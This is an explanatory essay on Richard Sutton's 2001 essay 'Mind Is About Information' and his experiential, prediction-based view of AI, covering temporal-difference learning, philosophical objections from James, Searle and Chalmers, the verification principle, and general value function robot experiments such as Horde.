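# Richard Sutton's essay "Mind Is About Information" and the experiential view of AI

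## Background: Sutton's early essays and the terms they use

"Mind Is About Information" is a short essay that the computer scientist Richard Sutton dated 19 November 2001 and posted on a personal website. Sutton argues that a mind is whatever makes choices, so its work is to turn incoming bits into outgoing bits for some purpose. The essay is one of six he wrote in 2000 and 2001. Most of the other five are about the practical problem of how a machine could find out for itself whether what it knows is right. Together the six set out an experiential view of intelligence, in which an intelligent system learns from its own stream of sensations and actions, and its knowledge consists of claims about that stream.

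### Sutton and reinforcement learning

Sutton took his first degree in psychology at Stanford before moving into computing. According to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), a profile from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific advisor, he was frustrated by what he saw as psychology's resistance to new ideas. He went on to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, where Andrew Barto supervised his doctorate. They spent the following decades building reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to behave better when guided only by a signal of how well it is doing. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, named Barto and Sutton the 2024 winners and described the book as still the standard reference in the field, with more than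 75,000 citations.

ACM ranks temporal-difference learning as the pair's foremost contribution, and much of what Sutton later wrote about minds grows out of it. Sutton (1988) explained the method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* with the example of a weather forecaster who tries each day to predict whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster gives rain a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. The conventional way to learn is to wait for Saturday and compare each forecast with the actual weather. A temporal-difference learner compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's, so on Tuesday it already raises its forecast for days like Monday. If it corrects a tenth of the gap each time, that forecast rises to 52.5%. A conventional learner correcting at the same rate would change the forecast only after Saturday, to 55% if it rained or 45% if it stayed dry.

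Suppose the forecasts for the rest of the week are 60%, 80% and 90%, and then it rains. The day-to-day changes are +25, −15, +20, +10 and +10, which add up to +50, the gap between Monday's forecast and the outcome. So a learner that passes each change back in full to all the earlier days makes the same total correction as the conventional one, without having to store the whole week's data. Sutton proved this for predictions that are weighted sums of the observations. He then described a family of methods that correct older forecasts less, and in the extreme case correct only the latest one. He argued that these methods learn faster. The proofs in the 1988 paper cover special cases, and the advantage exists only when evidence arrives gradually. If the outcome arrives on the next step, temporal-difference learning and the conventional method are the same.

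Two remarks in that paper anticipate the essays. The learner needs no teacher, because its training examples come directly from the order of its ordinary sensory input. The method can also predict any event, whether or not the event has to do with a goal. In 1988 Sutton presented these as advantages of an algorithm, but by 2000 he was building a theory of knowledge on them.

The Royal Society's *Professor Rich Sutton FRS* credits Sutton with the original papers on methods that DeepMind's AlphaZero used to learn Go and chess beyond human level, and that neuroscientists have adopted as models of dopamine. Sutton worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2023 and has long been a professor at the University of Alberta. More recently, he co-founded Oak Lab, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

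### Six short essays

Sutton wrote the essays while at the AT&T Shannon Laboratory in New Jersey, where he was on the staff from 1998 to 2002.

| Date | Essay | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2000 | "Mind Is About Conditional Predictions" | Much of what we know consists of predictions of what would happen if we behaved in a certain way |
| 6 April 2001 | "Subjective Knowledge" | All knowledge comes down to an individual's own sensations and actions |
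| 12 November 2001 | "What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence" | Researchers have kept responsibilities that they should hand over to the machine |
| 14 November 2001 | "Verification" | A machine that looks after its own knowledge needs tests that it can run itself |
| 15 November 2001 | "Verification, the Key to AI" | Without such tests a machine can neither create knowledge nor maintain it |
| 19 November 2001 | "Mind Is About Information" | A mind makes choices, and so turns bits into other bits for a purpose |

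Most of Sutton's early essays address the same problem. AI systems of the time held knowledge that people had entered by hand, and people had to find and fix any mistakes in it. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) objected that a system that depends on its makers in this way cannot grow past what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

Sutton wrote the last four essays within eight days, and the first three of those read as a single argument. On 12 November he asked whether people or the machine should keep an AI's knowledge correct, but he went no further, admitting that it was hard to see how the machine could do it. Two days later he asked what the machine would need. The next day, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), he turned the answer into a general principle. Four days later, in "Mind Is About Information", he dropped verification and asked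 what a mind is.

None of these essays is finished work. "Subjective Knowledge" ends with a list of Sutton's notes to himself, including a reminder to relate the view to logical positivism, the philosophical movement that tied a statement's meaning to the observations that would confirm it. In one essay Sutton apologizes for how broad his criticism is, and in another he says that arguing his points properly would take a long time and gives only the highlights. The essays report no experiments and are best read as statements of a research programme. Sutton has strong technical results, but they do not by themselves establish the philosophy. He has stuck to the programme, and his Amii staff page, *Richard S. Sutton*, still gives his aim as a prediction-based approach to representing knowledge.

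### The vocabulary

The essays assume some of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery is enough to explain it.

The *agent* is the program that steers the vacuum. In general, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, step after step. An *observation*, which Sutton often calls a "sensation", is what the agent receives at one step, here the battery level, a bump against the front edge, or a signal from the charging dock. Its *actions* are driving forward, turning and stopping. At each step the agent also receives a number called the *reward*, and it tries to make the long-run total of these rewards large. Suppose the designers set the reward to 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else.

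A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, for example "when the battery is less than a fifth full, turn toward the dock's signal and drive". A *value function* predicts the total future reward from a given situation under a given policy. The hallway beside the dock has a high value and the gap behind the sofa a low one, even though the reward in both places is 0. Value also depends on what the agent would do, so the hallway would have a very low value under a policy of always turning away from the dock. A *world model* is the agent's predictions of what will follow from its possible actions, for example that driving forward from the kitchen door will end in a bump against the table leg.

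Agents commonly discount later rewards, so that the same reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Take a discount of 0.9 per step, and suppose that the vacuum will reach the dock on its third step. The reward on the first step counts in full, the reward on the second at 0.9, and the reward on the third at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

A reward of 10 on the third step is therefore worth 8.1 now. A detour around the sofa that delayed docking until the fifth step would reduce this to about 6.6, so an agent that compares values will take the shorter route.

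Along the short route, the value rises from 8.1 to 9 after one step and to 10 after two. Each value equals the reward collected on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the place where that step ends. Researchers call this relation the Bellman equation, and temporal-difference learning uses it. Suppose the vacuum wrongly values its starting place at 5 but correctly values the next place at 9. It takes one step, collects no reward, and gets a new estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the starting place, which is 3.1 higher than the old one. If it corrects a tenth of that error, its estimate becomes 5.31. Like the forecaster on Tuesday, the vacuum can correct its estimate before it reaches the dock, without being told the right answer.

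The arithmetic rests on an idealisation that Sutton (2000) adopts "for concreteness", that the world is a Markov decision process. In such a world, time moves in separate steps, and the chances of the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and the action the agent takes in it. A real vacuum's task is harder because two stretches of the same carpet in different rooms can produce identical observations, and the agent then has to work out from memory where it is. The agent also isn't given a description of the house. ACM explains that the standard theory of these processes assumes the agent knows how they work, whereas reinforcement learning lets both the environment and the rewards be unknown.

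The term that matters most for the experiential view is *experience*. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton defines it as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world, and treats reward as a special part of the sensation. This is narrower than everyday usage. A robot vacuum's experience would include its own bumps, but not a thousand photographs of living rooms in which people had labeled the furniture, even though the photographs would be very useful for building it. Sutton therefore says that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answer attached, does not involve experience at all.

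### What "Mind Is About Information" leaves out

Almost none of these terms appear in the November essay. Sutton writes there about choice, bits, purpose, trial and error, and sensors that turn large physical events into small signals. The essay does not contain the words "experience", "learning", "reward", "agent", "prediction" or "knowledge".

Some of the difference between "Mind Is About Information" and the experiential view is only wording. The essay's input bits are observations, and its output bits are actions. The passage closest to the experiential view describes a mind whose only contact with the outside is an interface of buttons and lights. The mind comes up with the idea of a physical world to explain the patterns in the lights. This is also the thesis of "Subjective Knowledge", and Sutton says it is the view he most appreciates. But he also says that the informational account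 of mind is equally compatible with treating physical reality as primary, so a reader can accept the essay's account without accepting this view.

"Mind Is About Information" also leaves out learning, which is a more serious omission. Sutton's first example of something slightly mindlike is a thermostat, and an ordinary thermostat learns nothing. People chose its temperature setting and wired its switch. By the essay's standard it still has a small share of mind, because it makes a distinction and acts on it. A chess program filled with its programmers' advice would have a larger share, yet Sutton had criticised that kind of system four days earlier as brittle and constantly in need of repair. A reader can therefore accept everything in the essay and still think that people should write a machine's knowledge for it.

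In the essay, a purpose is a fixed end that a creature pursues by varying its means. Sutton does not claim there that a single number, the reward, could represent any such end. He does claim this in "Fourteen Declarative Principles of Experience-Oriented Intelligence", where he also says that all knowledge of the world is prediction of experience and that learning never stops. The claim about reward is much stronger than the one about choice, and it could be false even if the claim about choice is true.

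The case for experience has to come from the companion essays, but their vocabulary varies. Of the six essays, only "Subjective Knowledge" uses the word "experience", and only the essay of March 2000 mentions reward. One of the two verification essays uses the terms "knowledge", "action" and "sensation", and the other discusses chess programs and databases. Readers therefore have to assemble the experiential view from the whole set. "Mind Is About Information" describes what a mind does, and the others describe how it could come to know anything.

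## Mind as choice, information and purpose

"Mind" is only a word, Sutton concedes at the start of "Mind Is About Information", and people can mean by it whatever they like. So he argues from how they use it, in four steps:

1. People treat a thing as more or less mindful depending on how far it seems to choose.
2. To choose is to tell one situation from another and to make something turn out differently as a result.
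3. Distinctions and differences are information, so the essential job of a mind is to process bits into other bits.
4. Nothing counts as a choice without some reason behind it, so a mind has purposes.

Sutton doesn't explain how to get from step 1 to step 3. Step 1 reports how people talk, and people often use mental terms loosely, as when they call the sea angry. Step 3 is a claim about what minds essentially do. Even if every choice involves information, a mind could still be more than its information processing. His more defensible claim is that information is a way of thinking about physical events that sometimes reveals more than their physical properties do.

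Little of this was new in 2001. Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* traces the attempt to build a mind out of information to Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing in the first years of information theory. Sutton's pairing of distinctions with differences also resembles an older definition of information, "a difference that makes a difference", which Edge's *A Difference That Makes a Difference* credits to Donald MacKay and Gregory Bateson.

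### The thermostat

Sutton's heading "Mind is Computational, not Material" is a milder claim than that minds aren't physical, and he explains it with an old mercury thermostat of the kind used in houses. The air temperature slightly bends a piece of metal, the bend tips a small lump of mercury, and the mercury sets off a fire in the furnace. A large physical quantity has become a tiny one, which has then triggered another large one.

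A mercury thermostat set to 20 degrees treats 5 degrees and 19 degrees alike, because it registers only one bit of information, whether the air is too cold. The heating depends only on which way the mercury tips, so a microchip that drew the same distinction would work just as well. Sutton thinks that brains work in a similar way. Strong forces strike the body, the senses turn them into tiny differences in nerve firing, and the muscles amplify the results into movement. The whole process is physical, but its middle part consists of small quantities that easily alter and divert one another, which Sutton calls information processing.

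### The bubble and the frog

Sutton explains purpose by starting with two things that don't choose. One could say a rock chooses to do nothing, but only by crediting it with the purpose of sitting still. A device can generate decisions at random, but people would hesitate to call them choices. Neither has a reason for what it does, and Sutton takes his account of reasons from the American psychologist William James.

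James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), contrasts objects that follow a fixed path, whether or not it gets them to an end, with animals and people, who hold the end fixed and vary the path. Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. If someone turns a jar full of water upside down over the pail, the bubbles lodge under the bottom of the jar and stay there, although a short trip down to the rim would free them. A frog in the same position also swims up and hits the glass, but then it explores until it has gone down and around the rim. Similarly, iron filings press forever against a card that covers the magnet, while Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet.

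Sutton quotes James as calling varying means toward fixed ends "the mark and criterion of mentality". James's original phrase is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality in a phenomenon", and the omission slightly changes the meaning. James wanted a sign for recognising mind from the outside, as fever is a sign of infection, and he used it to decide which actions belonged in his book. Sutton treats it as the essence of mind. He also leaves out James's view that intelligent agents have an idea of the end they have not yet reached, which helps to determine what they do.

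James knew that even a headless frog might pass the test. If an experimenter puts acid on the frog's right knee, it wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, concluded that even this behaviour had a purpose. James reported their reasoning without saying whether he accepted it. Sutton thinks mind comes in degrees, so he could grant the spinal cord a small amount of it.

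Sutton is too quick, though, when he says that AI researchers know James's idea as "generate and test" or trial and error. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, recounts an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman. Macfarlane's rats learned to swim through a maze to reach food. He then raised the floor so that they had to wade, which takes quite different movements. After a single run they did as well as before. These rats varied their means with hardly any trial and error, apparently because they had learned where the food was. The 2001 essay has only the frog that keeps trying things, but Sutton's later "Fourteen Declarative Principles" allow for cases like the rats, because they describe planning as learning from imagined experience.

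Sutton has now given two tests of mind, and they don't always agree:

| Thing | Turns input bits into output bits | Varies its means toward a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No |
| Random device | No: its output depends on no input | It varies, but toward no end |
| Thermostat | Yes, one bit | Hardly |
| Frog | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat has some latitude, because it runs the furnace for longer on a colder night, but it won't light the stove if the furnace fails. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper that offers a formal definition of an agent, uses a harder case, in which someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would keep calling for heat even as the room got colder. It is therefore not an agent by the paper's definition, which requires a system to adapt when the consequences of its actions change. The thermostat together with its design process does qualify,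 because the designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the heater. The paper treats most reinforcement learning agents the same way, since they would change their policy only if someone retrained them.

Sutton says purposiveness is central to mindfulness. If so, the frog is the better example, and the essay arguably has the wrong title. *The Mind as a Control System* (1993) had already argued that viewing the mind as a control system is more fruitful than viewing it as a computational one, and that computation is one of the things that can help with control.

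### Goals and observers

In 2016 Sutton returned to the thermostat in "The Definition of Intelligence", which starts from John McCarthy's description of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". That description leaves open what it means to have a goal. Sutton answers that having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer, not really a property of the system. A system has a goal, for a given observer, if that observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Understanding here includes predicting and controlling. Sutton borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of looking at a system a "stance".

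A homeowner does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house at a steady temperature. For the repairman, who has to know the mechanism, it has no goal. Similarly, a weak player does best to think of a chess computer as trying to win, but the person who wrote the program may predict it better, and beat it, by knowing how it works.

This partly revises the 2001 claim. The earlier essay already said that mindful things *appear* to choose, which leaves some room for an observer, but its frog had a purpose because of what it did under the jar. By 2016, varying the means is no longer part of the definition, and a thermostat achieves goals in its own small way, as do people and corporations. The new definition also has an awkward consequence, which Sutton doesn't discuss. Someone who understood a frog or a person as thoroughly as a repairman understands a thermostat might not need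 goals to explain what it did, and for that observer the frog or person would have none.

A goal can be relative to an observer without being arbitrary. *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns a similar idea into a calculation. It takes a record of what a system observed and did, and fits two descriptions to it. One treats the system as an agent and looks for the goal that best explains its actions, assuming the system usually takes the best action for that goal and occasionally a random one. The other treats it as a device and looks for the best mechanical rule from inputs to actions. The better description is the one that makes the record more probable. The rule "go up unless something is in the way" predicts everything James's bubble does, so saying that the bubble longs for air adds nothing. Predicting what a frog does under jars of many shapes would take a long list of mechanical rules, while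 "it wants air" would cover most cases.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in Sutton's direction, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. Speed is also relative, but a claim about how fast a train is moving relative to the ground can still be right or wrong.

### Buttons and lights

In his account of the thermostat, Sutton assumes the physical world and finds information in it. He prefers the buttons and lights model, which starts instead with a mind that has access only to its output bits (the buttons) and input bits (the lights).

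Suppose a mind can press two buttons, L and R, and see one light, which is on. It finds that every fourth press of L brings the light back on, and that a press of R undoes a press of L. It could store these as separate facts, or it could suppose that it is moving around a ring of four places, one of them lit. With the ring, it can predict before trying that three presses of R will do the same as one press of L. The ring is a very small physical world. It could also be mistaken, because a counter in an electronic circuit would produce the same lights, and no sequence of presses would reveal the difference.

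Sutton defends this view at length in "Subjective Knowledge". He considers someone who feels a room get hot while the thermometer shows no change. He treats the feeling of warmth as data, which nobody can dispute, and the room and the thermometer as part of the explanation. This reverses the usual priority, which would lead us to conclude that the room didn't really get hot. Objective facts get much of their authority from different people being able to check them and agree, but two people never have the same sensations to compare. To establish that what one of them calls red matches what the other calls red, they need theories about lighting, viewpoint and coloured glasses, and those theories must also rest on each person's own experience.

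Sutton says that he doesn't deny the physical world, which he calls the best hypothesis for explaining the data. But he also says that only mental things exist, namely experiences and the hypotheses that explain them. It is hard to dispute that an agent can learn about the world only through its inputs, as any robot illustrates. But it doesn't follow that nothing exists beyond inputs and hypotheses, which is a much stronger claim. For the mind at the buttons, the ring and the circuit are both hypotheses, but the circuit may really exist. In his later lecture slides, Sutton says that experience is the agent's only access to the world, and his approach to AI requires only this weaker claim.

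### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle would object to Sutton's talk of bits. A computer contains voltages, and engineers agree to treat some as 0 and others as 1. If that is enough for computation, anything can count as a computer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that something would still be a symbol only if someone treated it as one, whereas it has its mass whether or not anyone is looking. Searle even contrasts computers with thermostats, Sutton's favourite example of an information processor, because he defines a thermostat by its physical effect rather than by information processing.

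The best reply is Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), which is mainly a response to a more detailed argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam compares a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07, with a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so its condition in each minute can have its own name, from s1 to s7. If A means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would.

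Chalmers answers that Putnam has only matched labels to one run after the fact. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from A to B however it got into A, and behave correctly from any states the machine didn't enter in that run. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have put the rock in a different state.

He then finds that this isn't strict enough, since any object containing a clock and a dial could still pass as every such machine without inputs. So he also requires the system to have separate parts that depend on each other in the way the program specifies. A fake could meet that condition only if each part recorded the previous state of every part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No wall works this way, but Chalmers admits that his definition still allows such absurdly large fakes.

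This reply works well enough for brains and computers. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone in the philosophy of computation agrees that it would be very bad to let any object perform almost any computation. But the reply is less helpful for the thermostat. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement some machine with two states, so the thermostat's bit is real, but bits of that kind are nearly everywhere. The rock's "no" in the table's middle column then looks doubtful. Turning bits into bits can't do much to separate slightly mindlike things from mindless ones, so the distinction has to depend on purpose.

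### Brains as more than hardware

Sutton says that hardware is often unimportant. In 2016 the psychologist Robert Epstein denied that brains process information. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) quotes his view that information processing is a metaphor that has produced few, if any, insights in half a century. Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph in the nineteenth century, and Epstein expected the comparison with computers to be abandoned as that one was.

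The complexity scientist David Krakauer replied that Epstein had confused a metaphor with a mathematical model. In the technical sense, information is a reduction in uncertainty. Researchers can measure how much of it a signal carries, and they have used such measurements to build cochlear implants and brain-controlled robotic limbs. Krakauer also ties information to thermodynamic entropy. IAI News' *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* (2026) calls that link a myth, but the implants work whether or not it holds. They are good evidence for Sutton's picture of the senses, because a device made of quite different material can do part of their job, but they don't show that the same is true of everything a brain does.

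Searle makes that point more forcefully than Epstein. He argues that when someone sees a car approaching, particular electrochemical processes in the brain cause a particular conscious experience. A computer model of vision might output the sentence "There is a car coming toward me", but that output isn't the experience, just as a model of a hurricane doesn't get anything wet. Chalmers himself says only that it is plausible, not obvious, that minds arise from causal organisation.

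Sutton could answer that "Mind Is About Information" is about choosing and never mentions consciousness. A machine that sees the car and steers away has made the right choice, whatever it feels. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't apply to "Subjective Knowledge", where his example of indisputable data is somebody *feeling* warm. A light on a panel isn't obviously a feeling. For a theory of machines he can drop the feeling and keep the input bit, but then the claim that nobody can argue with experience loses some of its appeal.

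### The anvil

An agent that interacts with the world only through buttons and lights may also have trouble understanding that it can break. Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) makes this argument about a model taken from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, which is much like Sutton's. In this model, two programs, Alice and Everett, take turns. Alice is the agent and Everett is the rest of the world, and each can affect the other only by printing a 0 or a 1 on a tape.

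Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses, each with 25% probability: Everett always prints 0, always prints 1, copies her last bit, or reverses it. She prints 1 and gets 1 back, which rules out two hypotheses and raises the other two to 50% each. This reasoning is sound, and she could apply it to millions of hypotheses, but all of them would be about what Everett prints next. None would cover an anvil falling on Alice or a pill rewriting her memory. Bensinger calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes, because it treats itself as separate from the physical world.

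The best answer under the post came from a commenter called V_V, who argued that a clever enough learner will come up with a model of itself if it needs one to predict its observations. People start out as intuitive dualists too, and they still learn that drugs and head injuries change how they think. V_V added that the model can represent the agent's destruction indirectly, as a state of the world in which the agent can never gain reward again. Bensinger accepted this point but doubted that any single fix would cover everything an agent needs to know about its own hardware. Eight years later, Kosoy was still presenting technical work on the problem in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022).

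In Sutton's picture, the mind could invent a physical world that contains a body, with the mind's own workings inside it. But V_V's answer assumes that the agent can learn safely, and trial and error is a poor way to learn that a falling anvil would destroy you. The frog gets out from under the jar because bumping into glass does it little harm. An agent would have to learn about its own destruction in some other way, perhaps by watching an anvil land on a similar machine. It could test part of what it concluded by covering a camera and noticing which lights went dark, but it could never confirm from its own experience that they would all go dark permanently.

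## Knowledge that a machine can check for itself

Sutton thought the key to AI was a machine's ability to test its own knowledge. His verification principle is that a machine can build up knowledge, and keep it correct, only to the extent that it can test that knowledge itself. An agent can test much of what it needs to know about chairs, doorways and buses, though it cannot test a belief about its own permanent destruction. By 2006 the principle had become one of his research slogans, "Don't ask the agent to know what it can't verify", as quoted in *Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans*.

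### Chess moves, backgammon positions and birds

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only partly passes Sutton's test. It chose a move by searching through possible continuations, and it could justify the move by the good position it led to at the end of the search. But it couldn't search to the end of the game, so it needed a scoring function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. People tuned that formula, and Deep Blue had no way to assess it. If the formula had overrated bishops, the search would have favored moves that kept bishops, and nothing in the search would have revealed the mistake.

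The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function, which Sutton counts as one of the program's main strengths. It used temporal-difference learning, with the result of each game as the final correction.

Both programs still relied on people to tell them what each move does. That is easy in a board game, where the rules cover everything, but it is much harder to write down whether Leslie will be in her office if you take her a bagel, or how long the drive to work will take. Sutton complained that the planning systems of his day required people to enter all such effects by hand, even though these effects might make up most of what a system knew. In Sequoia Capital's interview, his co-founder Khurram Javed makes the same complaint about simulators. An agent can correct a model it learned itself, but a simulator built by engineers improves only when the engineers notice an error.

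CYC, Doug Lenat's huge database of common sense, does worst on this test. It could store the statement that birds have wings, but it couldn't check whether they do. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions* (Ring, 2021), which grew out of work with Sutton, gives a better example. The CYC project once asked visitors to its website to confirm statements it couldn't settle, including that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. Almost nobody has read this or weighed the two, but anyone who has picked up both can answer.

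Sutton's objection that systems whose knowledge people must check cannot grow beyond what their makers can keep in mind seems too strong. Volunteers keep Wikipedia mostly correct, though each understands only a small part of it. But a robot could crash by acting on an obvious error that a Wikipedia reader would ignore.

### Trying to sit

A robot with a camera might have a detector that responds to chairs. Its knowledge of chairs is then grounded, because it connects to the robot's sensations. In "Verification", Sutton (2001) argues that grounding isn't enough, since people would still have to tell the robot which of its detections really were chairs. If the robot can also try to sit down, and can measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector by itself. He thought most robots of the time had plenty of grounded knowledge and almost no way to verify it. A robot might classify something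 as a doorway, fail to get through it, and learn nothing about doorways from the failure.

The test is also separate from the routine for acting. A robot may know how to find the stairs, go down a floor and walk to the lunchroom, but still be unable to tell whether it has arrived.

Tests of this kind take a lot of work. Typing "There is a book on the table" into a database takes a moment, but even a partial test involves all the sights and touches of picking up a book. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a slower example, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

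The sitting test also doesn't identify chairs exactly. A low wall would pass, and an antique chair behind a museum rope would never be tested. Sutton accepts this, and calls what the robot has learned to recognise a "sittable thing". He expects a machine that maintains its own knowledge to form categories that may differ from people's. This is a problem if the machine has to discuss chairs with people.

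### Conditional predictions

The essay of March 2000 describes a form of knowledge that comes with its own test. A conditional prediction, as Sutton (2000) defines it, depends on three things: the state in which the agent makes it, the policy the agent would follow, and an outcome, meaning an event that settles when to check. In symbols, the correct prediction from state *s* under policy π is

*f*(*s*) = E[ *z*(S_T) | S_0 = *s*, actions follow π ],

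where T is the step at which the outcome occurs, S_T is the situation at that step, and *z* is whatever the agent wants to know about it. E stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions.

In a prediction about the drive to work, the state is being at home at eight o'clock, the policy is driving the usual route, the outcome is arriving, and *z* is the number of minutes since departure. If the drive takes 20 minutes on three days out of four and 40 minutes on the other, the correct prediction is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 minutes. For a yes-or-no question, *z* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the expected value is the probability of yes.

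Sutton says that the agent can check a prediction simply by following the policy until the outcome occurs and comparing the two. This makes checking sound a little too easy. If the prediction is an expected value, such as an average driving time of 25 minutes, a single drive may take more or less time, so the agent can usually test the prediction only by recording many outcomes.

Waiting for an outcome also makes some everyday facts much easier to express. Suppose you know that if you go to the street corner at 12:00, a bus will come by 1:00. It might seem natural to store this as a one-in-six chance of a bus in each ten-minute interval. But if the agent treats the six chances as independent, it calculates the probability of a bus within the hour as

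1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67.

If the chance of the bus arriving is fixed at 1/6 for each interval, a bus that is certain to come fails to appear about one time in three. To be correct, the chance has to rise with each interval that passes without a bus, from 1/6 to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. Sutton's form doesn't require the agent to know anything about the individual intervals. The agent can take the clock reaching 1:00 as the outcome and predict that the bus will have come, or take the bus's arrival as the outcome and predict that the time will be 1:00 or earlier.

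Like the weather forecaster, the agent can also start learning before the outcome occurs. At a stop with a less reliable service, suppose it gives the bus a probability of 0.6 of coming by 1:00. At the next step it sees a queue forming and raises this to 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, a temporal-difference learner changes its prediction for the earlier situation to

0.6 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.62.

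Here one prediction corrects another before either has been checked against the outcome, so the 0.8 could be wrong. The last step uses the actual outcome, whether the bus came or not, and over repeated visits that result spreads back to the earlier predictions.

### Robots that checked thousands of predictions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, turned this into a working system. They used a *general value function*, which is a value function with the reward replaced by any signal the designer likes. It predicts the total

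G = r(S_1) + r(S_2) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T),

where *r* is the chosen signal, T is the step at which the prediction ends, and *z* is a final amount added at the end. With *r* set to 0, this is the conditional prediction of 2000. To ask how long a robot has before it hits something, the researchers chose the policy of always driving forward, set *r* to 1 at every step and *z* to 0, and ended the count when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. The total is then the number of steps left.

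Horde consists of many small learners, called demons, each of which learns the answer to one such question. The researchers ran it on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot that could drive into walls for hours without damage. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor. The demon's only input was the speed of one wheel, so it had no direct information about the surface. After each change, its predictions went wrong and it then corrected them.

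A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so Horde had to learn about other policies from the moments when the robot happened to act as those policies would. Researchers call this off-policy learning. In one experiment, the Critterbot spun at random for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours, while eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight did nearly as well as possible. Training one demon by letting it control the robot took about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken twice as long as training them together. In another experiment, a demon learned how to drive to a light using data from 8.5 hours of random wandering.

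Modayil, White and Sutton increased the number of predictions in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011). "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for the way people constantly anticipate what will happen to them next, such as the next note of a melody. The Critterbot followed the wall of a pen two metres across and passed a lamp on each lap, about every 40 seconds. It learned 2,160 predictions at once, covering all 53 of its sensor readings and 487 of the 6,065 features that the program computed from them, each at four time scales between 0.1 and 8 seconds. The discount γ sets the time scale, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount of 0.9875 gives 80 steps, or 8 seconds.

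A laptop updated all the predictions in 55 milliseconds, well within each time step, and most of the learning took 30 minutes. The prediction for the light sensor came to rise before the robot reached the lamp and to fall before it left. All the predictions were about a single policy, following the wall. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) said in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that they wanted to overcome this limitation.

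Work on a real drinking-water plant gives better evidence that knowledge must be kept up to date. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, took readings from 480 sensors every second. The plant draws on a river that runs clear under the winter ice and turns cloudy in the spring thaw, so what a system learns in one season may be wrong in the next. A system that kept learning while in use predicted more accurately than one that had learned only from old records.

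*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) describes a system that still uses this approach, to predict how long a machine will last and how it will fail. Temporal-difference learning lets the system learn from records that stop before the machine breaks down. When most of the available records were partial, its performance held up, while two comparison methods got much worse or collapsed. With complete records, it did about as well as the conventional approach of learning from the final outcome. People still have to define what counts as a failure, however. The researchers also chose some settings using the test data, so the results may overstate how well the system works.

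These systems can keep a very large number of small claims correct without a person checking them. But in all of them, people decided what the system would predict. The knowledge is also mostly about what a sensor will read over the next few seconds, which is far from knowing that birds have wings.

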